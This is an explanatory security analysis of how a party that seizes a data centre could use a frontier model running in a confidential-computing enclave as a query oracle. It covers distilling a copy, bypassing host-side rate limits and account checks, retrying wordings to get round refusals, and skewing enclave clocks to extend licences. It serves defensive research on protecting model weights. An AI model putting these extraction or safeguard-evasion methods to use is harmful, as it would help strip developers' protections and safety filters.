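# Seized enclaves as inference oracles: how much of a frontier model an operator can copy by querying it

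## What a hostile operator controls after taking over a running enclave

A large language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, so most developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day) keep the weights secret and sell access to the answers. They sometimes run the models outside their own buildings. Running a model near its users shortens their wait, some customers want the model on their own premises, and cheap energy, quick permits and subsidies draw AI data centres abroad, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

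A developer that runs its model on someone else's hardware risks having the hardware's owner copy the weights. The usual technical defense is an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is an area of the machine whose memory the operator cannot read or alter. The chip itself blocks access, even if the operator fully controls the operating system. This approach is called confidential computing. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* recommended it for protecting weights. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though the technology was not yet ready for production use.

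An enclave hides the model's weights from the operator but has to return answers to whoever sends the queries. A hostile party that takes over the building while the enclave is running therefore acquires an inference oracle, a model it can query freely but not inspect. It can train its own model on the answers, and how much of the original it could copy this way depends first on what it controls.

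### How the weights reach the enclave

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, describes a reference design with three parties: the model owner, who holds the rights to the weights; the user, who sends prompts; and the service provider, here the host operator, who runs the building and the machines.

The model owner first encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a separate key server. The encrypted file can then be stored in ordinary cloud storage, because it is useless without the key. The host operator starts an enclave from a program image, which contains the serving code that loads the model and answers queries. This image holds no secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise that every party should be able to audit its source, and warn that anyone could extract a secret hidden in it by reverse engineering.

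The key server verifies what the enclave is running before it sends the weights key. The hardware computes hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the serving code, the operating system and the boot process, and signs them with a key rooted in the hardware. Changing a single byte of the serving code would change its hash. The signed statement, called the attestation, also contains a temporary public key whose private half exists only inside the enclave. The key server checks the signature and the hashes, then encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it back, a step called key release. All of this traffic passes through the host operator's programs because the enclave has no other route out, but those programs carry only ciphertext.

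The enclave can now decrypt the weights, but most of the arithmetic usually happens on GPUs, which are physically separate from the main processor. Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own enclave features. In one arrangement, the processor's enclave decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the GPU and sends them over, and the GPU decrypts them into its own protected memory.

That protection has gaps. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that confidential computing guards GPU memory with access controls but does not encrypt its contents while the chip is working. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, adds that NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips rely on the processor's enclave for memory isolation, and that commercial threat models exclude physical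 attacks. An operator with custody of the machines might well try a physical attack. Even if every such attempt fails and no one can forge an attestation, the operator can still use the enclave as an oracle by querying the model and recording its answers.

### One query in, one answer out

A user's software requests the enclave's attestation and checks it, much as the key server did. It then encrypts the prompt with a public key from the attestation and sends the ciphertext to the host, where a proxy program passes it into the enclave. There the serving code decrypts the prompt, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through the weights on the GPU to get a score for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. It then encrypts the answer for the user and sends it back by the same route.

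The host operator has relayed the whole conversation without reading any of it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler variant in which the service provider decrypts each prompt and forwards it to the enclave. This protects the weights equally well, but the host can read every prompt and answer.

In both variants, the enclave proves to the key server what code it is running, and it can prove the same to the user. The reference design has no step in which the user proves anything to the enclave. Commercial services identify and limit users through accounts, billing and rate limits, which may well run on the host's side of the boundary.

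### After the takeover

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model already covers something close to a hostile party taking over the building while the enclave is serving. In that model, the attacker has complete control of every machine and network around the enclave, and of the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

The new operator controls the power but has a strong reason to leave it on, because a shutdown would clear the released key and the decrypted weights from memory. It also controls the network, so it can delay or drop any message between the enclave and the model owner, or disconnect the site from the outside world. It decides when the enclave's processes run and for how long. It holds the disks, including any records the enclave has saved there, and can copy those records and later restore the old copy, which is called rollback.

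The operator also controls every client. It can disconnect the paying customers and send its own prompts continuously, at the hardware's full speed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says a production system must keep outputs encrypted until they reach authorised recipients. After a seizure, the operator is the recipient, so the encryption no longer protects the outputs from it. The same encryption prevents the model owner from seeing what anyone is asking.

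The operator cannot read the weights or the key that decrypts them. It can study the serving code, which was never secret, but it cannot change the copy that is running. If it launches an altered copy, the hashes will not match and the key server will not send the key. A bug in the serving code could undo these protections, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several kinds that might, such as errors in parsing incoming data. Without such a bug, the operator can only use the program as the model owner wrote it.

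### Why withholding keys does not stop it

The model owner's obvious response is to set the key server to refuse the site's requests. This helps somewhat, because the operator needs a fresh key release to start a second enclave, move the model to other machines or bring it back after a power failure.

An enclave that is already running can answer queries without contacting the key server again, because it obtained its key at startup and holds the decrypted weights in protected memory. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner keep the key server offline and connect it only when an enclave has to decrypt the weights, which would be impossible if serving depended on it. They also advise removing an enclave's access to keys when the owner retires it. This prevents a restart but has no effect on an enclave that someone keeps running.

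RAND's stricter requirements could leave the owner with even less to withhold. For the two highest of its five security levels, RAND calls for the weights to be encrypted with a key that the enclave generates and that never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to mean running the key server inside the enclave. This protects against a corrupt or hacked cloud administrator, who could otherwise edit the key server's access rules and decrypt the weights. In a seizure, though, the key server would be in the captured building.

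After a takeover, the owner can stop the enclave from answering queries only through its serving code. That code could include a licence check, which stops answers when the owner's permission expires, or a query quota, which stops them after a set number. The owner would have to build in either one beforehand, because the operator controls the network that any later update would have to cross. The reference design has neither, and its serving code just decrypts the model, loads it and runs it.

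### An oracle compared with stolen weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and it doesn't require knowing the teacher's weights. The operator would write or collect a large set of prompts, send them to the enclave, record the answers, and train the student to give a higher probability to each token the teacher produced. If the serving code also returns log-probabilities, the teacher's scores for the tokens it might have chosen, the student can learn more from each position in the text.

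RAND uses "model extraction" to mean working out a model's weights from its answers, and treats distillation separately. The experts it interviewed had views on the difficulty of extraction "ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term more broadly. It counts distillation as a form of extraction, and reports that distilled copies have matched private models and even beaten them on relevant benchmarks. A benchmark covers only some tasks, so a copy can do very well on one and still fall far short of the original on other tasks.

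An operator with an oracle is in a different position from a thief with the weights.

| | With stolen weights | With a seized enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | An exact copy, for the cost of storage | No copy; a student that approximates the model, for the cost of queries and training |
| Fine-tuning | Any further training the thief wants | Only of the student |
| Removing safeguards | Further training can weaken refusals, and the thief can leave out any filters | Refusals in the weights and filters in the serving code stay in place |
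| Running elsewhere | On any suitable hardware, in any number | Only on the seized machines, and only until they lose power |
| Direct use | At full strength, on as many chips as the thief has | At full strength, on the seized chips |

The enclave only partly protects the model's safeguards. The operator can immediately remove any filter that the owner left outside the enclave, on the host's machines. Refusals trained into the model remain, but the operator can try one wording after another to get around them, with no account to lose and nobody watching. RAND's recommendations for its third security level include monitoring and blocking malicious queries, but both require a defender who can still see the traffic. The operator also decides what goes into the student model's training, and can leave the refusals out.

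Even without training a student, an operator could use the frontier model directly, for example to write software or analyse data. It would have the model at full quality from the first hour, limited by the speed of the seized hardware and by whatever the model refuses to do. Thiergart and colleagues argue that as AI companies approach fully automated research, a growing share of a frontier model's value comes from the research it can do inside the company rather than from sales to customers. If they are right, a few captured racks would be worth having just for the work the model could do. The operator could also use the answers to its own engineering questions as training data for a student.

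On the table's comparison, the model owner is still far better off losing an enclave than losing the weights. Stolen weights are lost permanently and the thief can copy them at will, whereas the oracle is confined to one set of machines and disappears at the first power cut. The operator can use distillation to get weights of its own that it can keep, though probably for a worse model.

### What the literature on confidential inference covers

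Pattern Labs and Anthropic require defences against anyone who tries to work out a model's weights or architecture by reverse-engineering the deployed system. They also tell each party to treat the others as attackers, which would make a user, or an operator posing as one, a threat to the weights. Their list of specific risks covers flaws in enclaves and GPUs, tampering by suppliers, broken cryptography, intercepted traffic, badly configured key servers and compromised build systems, but not an operator who sends ordinary queries and keeps the answers. They say the list is not a comprehensive security review, but it leaves the reverse-engineering requirement without a described attack or a proposed defence.

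Other work on enclaves also leaves out copying a model by querying it. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's computation between a processor enclave and an ordinary GPU, and explicitly puts model stealing through crafted prompts out of scope. That is reasonable because its purpose is to hide users' prompts from a service provider that already owns the model. The omission is harder to excuse in *TZ-LLM* (2025), a system for protecting models on devices with Arm processors, because the attacker may be the person holding the device, who can presumably ask the model anything. Its threat model covers direct reading of memory and storage, malicious peripherals and attempts to trick the protected software into leaking parameters, but does not mention ordinary queries.

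*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) is an exception. Its threat model includes an adversary who trains a substitute model on the answers, and it tests a defence that slightly randomises the outputs. Without the defence, substitutes trained on 1,000 queries agreed closely with the originals. The defence lowered the substitute's score on BLEU, a measure of text overlap that runs from 0 to 1, to below 0.12, and the substitute matched at most 56.4% of the original's tokens. This is weak evidence about a seized site, because the prototype ran LLaMA-2 on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and an operator with a rack of data-centre GPUs would not stop at 1,000 queries.

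Writers on weight security in general have seen this problem more clearly than writers on enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them to distil the model. They would protect the outputs with an isolated network in facilities that the AI company controls, but a seizure removes that control. RAND recommends a category of measures called oracle protection, which starts with a cap on queries from any one set of credentials and, at a higher security level, adds small random changes to the outputs. RAND considers its AI-specific measures less reliable than most of the others it recommends. It also notes that an attacker with an employee's credentials could reset a customer's rate-limit counters and so make distillation possible. A hostile operator may not need to steal credentials if the system that issues them and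 counts queries runs on its own machines.

Another measure proposed by RAND would restrict theft of the weights far more than copying by query. For its fourth level, RAND suggests using hardware, such as a cable of limited bandwidth, to restrict all data leaving the protected system each year to a small fraction of the size of the weights, for example 5%. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, a 5% limit would be 50 gigabytes a year, and smuggling out the full weights would take twenty years. At roughly four bytes a token, the same limit would allow more than 12 billion tokens of answers a year, and the operator could get more by replacing the cable.

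### Seizures on record

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of anyone seizing a working facility that hosted a closed model's weights. The closest recent events are attacks that damaged data centres. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East, and Brookings reports structural damage, power loss and flooding from the fire-suppression systems. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, places two of the sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. Emirati planners have since considered air defences, underground halls and spreading the wider campus over several sites, all to protect against missiles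 and drones. An attack that cuts a site's power also wipes the memory of any enclave inside it, so bombing a data centre puts the weights at less risk of theft than capturing it does.

Governments seize AI hardware. *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026) reported that Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October over an alleged permit violation. The servers were in transit and had no running model to query.

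The closest precedent for a takeover is the 2021 coup in Myanmar. On the day of the coup, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country and held resisting employees at gunpoint. RAND cites this as an example of a military takeover, which it considers not too difficult for a state, though it would probably provoke severe retaliation. It adds that foreign armies might start to attack sites holding frontier models if those models become strategically important enough.

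A host government may not need force to take over a data centre. Brookings points out that host governments can have legal powers to make companies disclose data or alter their operations. Such an order could change who controls a data centre overnight without replacing the staff or cutting the power, and it might never be reported.

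## NVIDIA's reference design: which limits depend on the host

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain how the weights reach an enclave, but say little about the gateways, user accounts, rate limits and logs around a commercial service. NVIDIA covers these in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing*, a reference architecture for running closed models on a customer's own hardware. It has one version for virtual machines and one for Kubernetes, which runs programs across a cluster of servers. Both were last updated on 1 June 2026. In both versions, nearly every control that could limit queries runs outside the enclave on the customer's side, so a hostile party that took over the site would control them too.

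This follows from the architecture's purpose. NVIDIA's *Introduction* describes a service in which customers depend less on "metered API usage" and the model owner sees neither inputs nor outputs. This gives honest customers privacy and predictable costs, but the model owner loses the usage metering and view of traffic that a cloud service would normally use to notice someone harvesting answers.

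### How the two versions run a model

In the virtual-machine version, the model owner builds a guest image (a disk image containing an operating system and the serving code) and ships it with the encrypted weights. The host operator starts the image as a confidential virtual machine, which is the enclave.

In the Kubernetes version, the owner ships a signed container image instead. Kubernetes picks a suitable server and starts the program as a pod, the smallest unit it manages. An open-source program called Kata Containers gives the pod its own small virtual machine, which the hardware protects as an enclave. The open-source form of this version became generally available in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*, and supports chips including the H100, H200 and B200.

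To the customer's other software, both versions look like an ordinary web service that accepts prompts over HTTPS.

### Who is trusted with what

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among seven parties. The model owner writes the policy for releasing the weights key. The others trust it to define the approved workload, but it gets no access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs. The host operator runs the physical machines, firmware, network, storage and monitoring. The others trust it to launch the service correctly and keep it available, but it never gets the unencrypted weights, their keys or the contents of the enclave's memory.

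A key-release authority runs the key server, keeps the list of approved hashes and audits each release. According to NVIDIA's *Primary Roles*, the model owner either fills this role itself or contracts a delegate. The other parties trust the authority to apply the policy correctly, and by default it cannot administer the host machines. A software provider supplies the attestation tools and the rest of the enclave software, and the other parties rely on it to build this software correctly and patch it.

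The remaining three parties are on the customer's side, and none of them can see the weights. The enterprise data owner, the customer itself, decides who may use the model, what data they may send and how long to keep the outputs. An application developer builds the gateway and the software that authorises users. The end users write the prompts, and the other parties trust them only to send authorised inputs to approved applications.

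Whoever seizes the site takes over the host operator's role and can also act as the customer, the application developer and every user. Hardware and encryption protect the weights, but only policies and contracts keep those roles apart. The model owner keeps only the guest image, which is already running, and perhaps the key server, if it is elsewhere.

### Where each control sits

| Control | Inside or outside the enclave | Who runs it | After the host operator turns hostile |
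|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Outside | Host operator and application developer | The operator can reconfigure it or go around it |
| User authorisation | Outside | Application developer, under the customer's policy | The operator can approve anyone and create new users |
| Rate limiting | Outside, if the customer has any | Host operator | The operator can raise the limit or switch it off |
| Logging | Events come from inside; collection is outside | Model owner chooses the events; host operator collects them | The operator can discard everything |
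| Network rules | Outside | Host operator and its security team | The operator can admit any caller and block any outgoing connection |
| Key release | Outside the serving enclave, on site or elsewhere | Model owner or its delegate | The owner may be able to refuse new releases; the running enclave is unaffected |
| Guest image | Inside | Model owner builds it; host operator launches it | It keeps running unchanged, with any limits the owner built in |

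The gateway receives users' requests, checks who is calling and forwards approved traffic to the enclave. Customers can use whatever gateway or load balancer they already have, according to NVIDIA's *Network and Service Integration*. NVIDIA's *Appendix F. Deployment Detail Checklist* lists the host operator and its security team as the owners of the gateway, the firewall rules, the service identities and the TLS certificates, which prove a server's identity.

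NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can read prompts, answers or request metadata to be within the attested boundary. This rule might have put the gateway inside the enclave, because a gateway that identifies callers would normally read at least some metadata. However, NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* places the enclave's endpoint behind a gateway or load balancer.

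NVIDIA does not require rate limiting in the Kubernetes version. Its *Required Capabilities* lists six things an implementation needs: a confidential runtime, a measured pod, a GPU in confidential mode, an attestation verifier, a key-release service, and logs that leave out confidential content. A customer could add a rate limit, and NVIDIA's other products suggest where it would go. NVIDIA's separate guidance on inference clusters puts rate limits and identity checks where traffic enters the cluster. Its *NVCF Rate Limiter*, a package for customers who run NVIDIA's Cloud Functions software themselves, installs in the control plane that the customer manages. The package's stated purpose is to protect the service from excessive request rates, not to prevent someone from copying the model.

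According to NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the model owner decides which log events the serving code emits, and the host operator decides whether to collect them. Logging of prompts and answers should be off by default. The operator collects measures such as throughput and GPU use, which would show an enclave running at full capacity all night, but the owner has no access to the operator's logs. Unless the owner negotiated its own feed, it might not notice heavy querying, even by a legitimate customer.

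The network rules do allow such a feed. The firewall admits requests from the approved gateway and lets the enclave contact the attestation verifier and the key server. It can also allow traffic to the model owner's licensing or telemetry service, "if contractually allowed". *Primary Roles* lists "licensing logic" among the things a model owner needs to protect, so NVIDIA evidently expects some owners to put a licence check in the enclave. NVIDIA leaves the check's design to them, including what the serving code should do when it cannot reach the licensing service.

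### Key release happens at startup

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event". In one acceptance test in NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the model owner disables the model's key, and decryption is expected to fail "during boot or startup". None of the tests covers withdrawing permission from an enclave that is already answering queries. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* describes the effect of the emergency procedure as stopping key release, so it doesn't withdraw permission from a running enclave either.

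The location of the key server determines whether the operator can restart the model. In the virtual-machine version, the model owner loads the keys and the release policy into a key manager on the customer's premises, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*. The Kubernetes version allows a key server inside or outside the cluster. If the key server is on site, the hostile operator captures it with everything else.

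The operator might still be unable to extract the keys or change the policy, especially if a tamper-resistant hardware module holds them. But the policy already approves this guest image, so the key server would presumably release the key each time the operator restarted the enclave or started another one on hardware that the policy accepts. The operator could then restore the oracle after a power cut and expand it with more machines.

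Expired reference data could eventually stop these restarts. To check an enclave, the verifier needs collateral that includes signed reference values for the hardware, and attestation fails once that collateral expires. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* for virtual machines notes that sites without an outside connection have to store GPU collateral in advance. A seized and isolated site could restart its enclaves only until the stored copy expired, assuming the verifier's clock was right. An enclave that stayed on would not need the collateral.

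Fortanix, a security company whose key manager NVIDIA uses in the virtual-machine version, advertises a stronger control. Its sales page says that if an enclave deviates at all from its verified state, the key is revoked and the workload terminated. Even if this works as advertised, it would not respond to a seizure, because the same image would still be running on the same chips and nothing that attestation measures would have changed. NVIDIA's description of the Fortanix setup also mentions attestation "heartbeats", but as a signal for the host's operators to monitor.

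### What the guest image can enforce

The guest image is the only control in the table that the operator cannot change or bypass. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives a virtual machine profile in which the image has remote login disabled and no root shell, so the operator cannot log in and edit a limit. An altered image would fail attestation, so a licence check or query quota in the serving code would remain in force after a seizure. However, the operator could still interfere with the clock or stored counter that the check or quota relied on.

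The limit's settings need the same protection as its code. NVIDIA warns that environment variables and ConfigMaps, which Kubernetes uses to pass settings to a program at startup, can be manipulated unless the key server delivers them as sealed secrets. If the serving code read its daily token limit from an ordinary environment variable, an operator with an on-site key server could restart the pod with a limit a thousand times higher without changing the model owner's code. The owner can prevent this by fixing the number in the measured image or sending it as a sealed secret.

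NVIDIA also documents a "tenant-controlled host" mode, intended for AI labs and model providers with dedicated machines, in which the model owner runs the host software as well as the enclave. The owner could then run its own gateway and rate limiter, even in someone else's building. The captor could still cut the owner's connection to them, and the owner would have to staff and maintain every site, which is much of the work the customer-run design spares the owner.

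### A per-user limit at the gateway

A host-run limit would do little to restrain a hostile operator. In an example with invented numbers, a company's gateway allows each of 300 employees 200,000 tokens of answers a day, or 60 million in total. The hardware can generate 5,000 tokens a second, or 432 million a day. The limit keeps output below 14% of that capacity only while the company runs the gateway honestly.

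The site's maximum daily output is the smaller of *N* × *L* and *C*, where *N* is the number of users, *L* is the daily token limit for each user and *C* is the hardware's daily capacity. The model owner may have agreed to *L* in a contract, but after a seizure the operator chooses *N*. If *L* is 200,000 tokens, 2,160 accounts are enough to reach the full capacity of 432 million tokens. A short script can create that many accounts, so the operator could use all of the capacity while the gateway still enforced the limit on each user.

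The operator doesn't need the extra accounts because it can raise *L* in the gateway's configuration or send prompts directly to the enclave from any machine its own firewall allows. The serving code could reject connections without the gateway's certificate, but the operator holds that certificate.

A more careful model owner could sign each user's credentials at its own offices and have the serving code check the signatures, so that the operator could not invent users. The operator might still obtain the credentials of the 300 real users, and if the gateway counted the tokens, the operator could use those credentials to generate as many as it liked. The limit would hold only if the serving code counted the tokens itself, and it would then be simpler to count every token the enclave produces, regardless of who requested it.

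The enclave's encryption hardly slows the queries either, so a hostile operator gets nearly the full speed of the hardware. When NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on its B300 chips, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests.

### An operator that keeps the service running

NVIDIA's threat model is mainly about who can read what. It covers a host administrator trying to read the enclave's memory, an attacker looking for unencrypted weights on a disk, theft of keys from ordinary storage, and debugging tools attached to the enclave. It excludes malicious guest images, bugs in the serving code, applications that log prompts, compromised key administrators, physical attacks, and side channels (indirect clues such as timing).

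NVIDIA's reference design also doesn't protect against loss of service. It relies on the host operator for availability because the operator can always turn off the machine, block the network or refuse to launch the enclave. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* repeats the point for Kubernetes, where the operator can refuse to schedule a workload or terminate it.

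For an ordinary customer, the worst thing an operator can do with this power is to stop the service. After a seizure, the model owner would want the service to stop, and the danger is that the operator will keep it running. An operator that keeps the power on, launches only the approved image and sends well-formed requests does nothing that is an attack under NVIDIA's threat model. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* for the Kubernetes version does not mention this problem and covers only container runtimes, server configurations and software support.

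The omission is understandable in a commercial design. NVIDIA assumes a customer who has signed a contract, pays for the service, can be sued, and can usually be charged more for heavy use. A model owner worried about seizure cannot rely on any of this.

### Closed models on customers' premises

Google already offers a closed frontier model, Gemini, that customers can run on their own premises. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), an air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, became generally available on Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025. A connected version was then in preview. Before the launch, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini as the first proprietary frontier model to become available on premises and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI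 did not support on-premises use of their latest models.

The customer can own the hardware. In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises*, Shirodkar, writing as the head of Google Distributed Cloud, said that customers could buy the NVIDIA Blackwell systems from Google or through other channels, and that the platform scales from one server to hundreds of racks. The host can also be a third company. The cloud company Cirrascale announced that it offers Gemini to its own clients in connected and air-gapped forms (StorageNewsletter, *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud*).

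Other developers are following, though the evidence comes from marketing pages. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names the AI developer SpaceXAI, which works with Dell to protect its weights on customers' premises, and the speech company Deepgram, which uses Fortanix. Fortanix quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, another speech company, about letting government, healthcare and finance customers run its models on their own servers.

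An air gap removes most of the model owner's remaining influence. If an owner followed NVIDIA's architecture at an air-gapped site, the key server and stored collateral would have to be on site, and the optional licensing connection could not exist. A hostile operator would not need to cut the network, and the owner, who would receive no telemetry in normal operation, could not detect a takeover by noticing that it had stopped.

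The published licence terms for these products rely on the customer's cooperation. A 2024 version of Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* grants a licence that the customer cannot transfer or sublicense, and that covers software on systems Google has approved in writing. When the subscription ends, the customer must stop using the software and delete all copies, but this requirement does not establish whether the software would also stop itself.

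Public documents contain less information about usage limits on the models. NVIDIA relies on records and audits for its own confidential-computing software. Customers must keep accurate records of their production use during the subscription and for three years afterwards. NVIDIA or an independent auditor may inspect them during business hours, normally no more than once a year, and a customer who has underpaid owes the difference with interest. Such an audit can recover money from a customer who used too much, but it comes months after the queries, and the auditor needs access to the records.

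## Licence expiry checked inside the enclave: SecureLease and trusted clocks

A licence check in the serving code can stop a model from answering queries while the operator still holds the site, whereas an audit can only show afterwards that a customer overused the model. Companies have put licence checks in ordinary software for decades, and attackers have found ways around them. *SecureLease* (Kumar, Panda and Sarangi, 2022) describes a system that uses Intel's SGX enclaves to make these checks much harder to skip. The system was built for conventional programs, but licensing an AI model raises some of the same problems.

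### How SecureLease protects the check

Kumar and colleagues defend against control-flow bending. A typical program calls a function to check the licence, then continues or exits depending on the result. The attacker runs the program on a simulated processor, finds the instruction that acts on the result, and forces it to take the other branch. In the database program MySQL, a single conditional jump determines whether a login is refused or given full access, so the attacker doesn't need to forge anything.

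If only the licence check runs inside an enclave, the attacker can't alter the check but can still make the rest of the program ignore a refusal. Running the whole program inside would prevent this, but the version of SGX in the study had only about 92 MB of protected memory for applications. One workload, a database join, ran more than 300 times slower entirely inside the enclave.

SecureLease therefore splits the program, putting the licence check in the enclave along with a few key functions that the program can't work without. For MySQL, the key function is the query parser, so an attacker who skips the check gets a database that can't process queries. The developer marks the key functions, and an algorithm finds groups of functions that often call each other. It moves whole groups into the enclave, smallest first, until it reaches a limit on memory or slowdown.

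In SecureLease, a lease is a permission that runs out after a set time or number of uses. The system represents every lease as a counter, so a 30-day trial is a counter that changes once a day. A trusted remote server issues the leases, and an enclave on the customer's machine keeps a supply for local programs. Checking every licence remotely would be very slow, because one remote attestation took three to four seconds and one test program made 500,000 licence checks in under a minute. Keeping leases locally removed about 99% of the remote attestations.

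Across 11 workloads on a desktop processor, the split programs ran 41.82% slower on average than unprotected ones, compared with 72.08% for the nearest competing system. The 41.82% includes only the slowdown from splitting the programs, not from obtaining leases.

### Putting the whole model server inside

A model owner today can avoid the split. A confidential virtual machine can hold the entire serving program and, in NVIDIA's tests, slowed it only slightly. The licence check and the code that produces the answers are then in the same measured image. An image with the check patched out would fail attestation, and so would a simulated processor. The operator can't get answers by ignoring the result of the check either, because the program produces them only after the check passes.

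Kumar and colleagues also conclude that the leasing logic must be in the protected code. SGX has a feature that decrypts a program's code after a server approves it, but, like key release, this happens only once.

An operator could pause the machine just after a successful check, resume it much later, and get whatever the code produces before the next check. Checking before every token limits this output to one token per request in progress. When the licence expires, the code should also erase the weights and their key from memory. If it only returned an error, an operator who later turned back the clock could query the model again.

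The operator can still pause the enclave at any moment and hold back any message. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, puts availability outside the threat model. NVIDIA's design does the same, and Intel's security specification for Linux guests excludes denial of service. But when the enclave checks a licence's expiry, a pause or a late message could extend the service if it affected how the enclave measures time.

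Kumar and colleagues don't specify a trusted clock for their daily counter. A model owner would have to find one.

### Where the enclave gets the time

Checking an expiry date requires the calendar date, while checking a renewal period requires only a reliable measure of elapsed time. An ordinary virtual machine gets both from its host, perhaps with corrections from a time server on a network that the host also controls. Intel's (2025) specification for TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines, describes a calendar clock whose starting value the host supplies when it initialises or updates the TDX software. Intel warns guests to treat this clock as "untrusted and insecure". An operator who can repeatedly set the date back can keep using an expired licence indefinitely.

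SGX once had a clock designed for uses such as enforcing the expiry of media licences on offline computers, an example given in Cen and Zhang's *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*. A separate security processor in the chipset kept a battery-backed clock, and an enclave supplied by Intel passed its readings to other enclaves over a protected connection. The readings were in seconds from a reference point and gave no calendar date. Each came with an identifier that changed if the clock was reset, for example when someone replaced the battery, so a program could detect that its measurement of elapsed time was no longer valid.

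This service no longer helps a model owner, because Intel removed it from all Linux platforms starting with version 2.9 of its SGX development kit, according to the company's support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*. Intel describes enclaves on server hardware as having no such service. The support article says some cloud companies use a remote time source instead, and points developers to the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip. In both cases the enclave has to call out through the untrusted host, which can delay the reply. *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne, 2025) also notes that an attacker who owns the TPM can configure its clock to run up to 32.5% fast or slow.

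AMD and Intel now protect a simpler clock inside the processor, the time-stamp counter (TSC) that every x86 processor uses to count clock cycles. Normally the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines, sets a ratio and an offset that determine what a guest sees when it reads the counter. A malicious hypervisor could use this control to make time appear to run backwards or far too fast (Dadhania, 2023, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*). With AMD's Secure TSC, the hypervisor cannot change these settings after it launches the guest. The host could still intercept the guest's attempts to read the counter, so a Linux patch terminates the guest if this happens (Dadhania, 2025, *x86/sev*).

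Intel TDX gives each guest a virtual counter that starts at zero when the host creates the guest and only counts upwards. The host sets the counter's frequency at creation, between 100 MHz and 10 GHz, and the guest can read it. Nakajima (2023) told a Linux developer in *x86/tdx* that the host cannot change the offset or scaling afterwards, because both are in memory that only Intel's TDX module can access. If the host alters a related processor setting, its next attempt to run the guest fails with an error.

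Both counters derive from the processor's own counter, which keeps running while a guest is paused, so a pause uses up licensed time. The operator also cannot freeze a TDX guest by putting the machine to sleep. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, suspending the machine to memory, or any deeper sleep, permanently destroys the guest.

Researchers have tried to build trusted clocks for SGX without these protections. *T-Lease* (2021) checks an untrusted timer using TSX, a now-deprecated Intel processor feature. *Triad* (2023) has a group of enclaves share the time with each other and fall back on a remote time server. It also compares the counter with the time known instructions take, and terminates the enclave if the two differ by more than 5%.

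Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne wrote their own version of Triad and found a way around that test. When an enclave starts, it measures how many counter ticks make up a second by asking the time server to wait for a set period before replying. The messages are encrypted, but the operator can guess from their timing which ones involve a long wait and delay only those. The enclave then overestimates the number of ticks in a second, so its clock runs slow even though nobody has tampered with the counter.

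*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) fixes this with longer measurements and consistency checks between enclaves, but it assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the host machines. After a seizure the operator controls every host on the site, so the owner would need most of the group's enclaves to be elsewhere, and the seized enclave would have to stop when it lost contact with them. For a new deployment, AMD's and Intel's protected counters are simpler and better suited.

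### A fixed expiry date

The simplest licence check compares the current time with an expiry date that the owner puts in the measured image or sends with the weights key. The protected counters don't give the current date, so the serving code needs to get it from the owner once, at startup. The code can send the owner's server a random number, receive a signed message containing that number and the current time, and count forward from that time.

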